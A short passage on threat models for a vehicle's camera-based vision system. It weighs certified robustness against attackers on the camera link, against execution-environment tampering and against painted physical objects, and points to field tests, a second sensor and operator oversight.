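For the vehicle, the value of a small radius depends mainly on who can reach the image data. An attacker who has compromised the link between camera and computer can make changes that the operator won't notice on the screen, and robust coverage limits what those changes achieve. The same attacker may also be able to alter the software, and DARPA has told bidders that tampering with a model's execution environment counts as a valid attack. An attacker who paints objects in the camera's view has no reason to stay within one brightness step,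 so for that threat the engineer has to rely on field tests, a second sensor and an operator who also looks at the picture.
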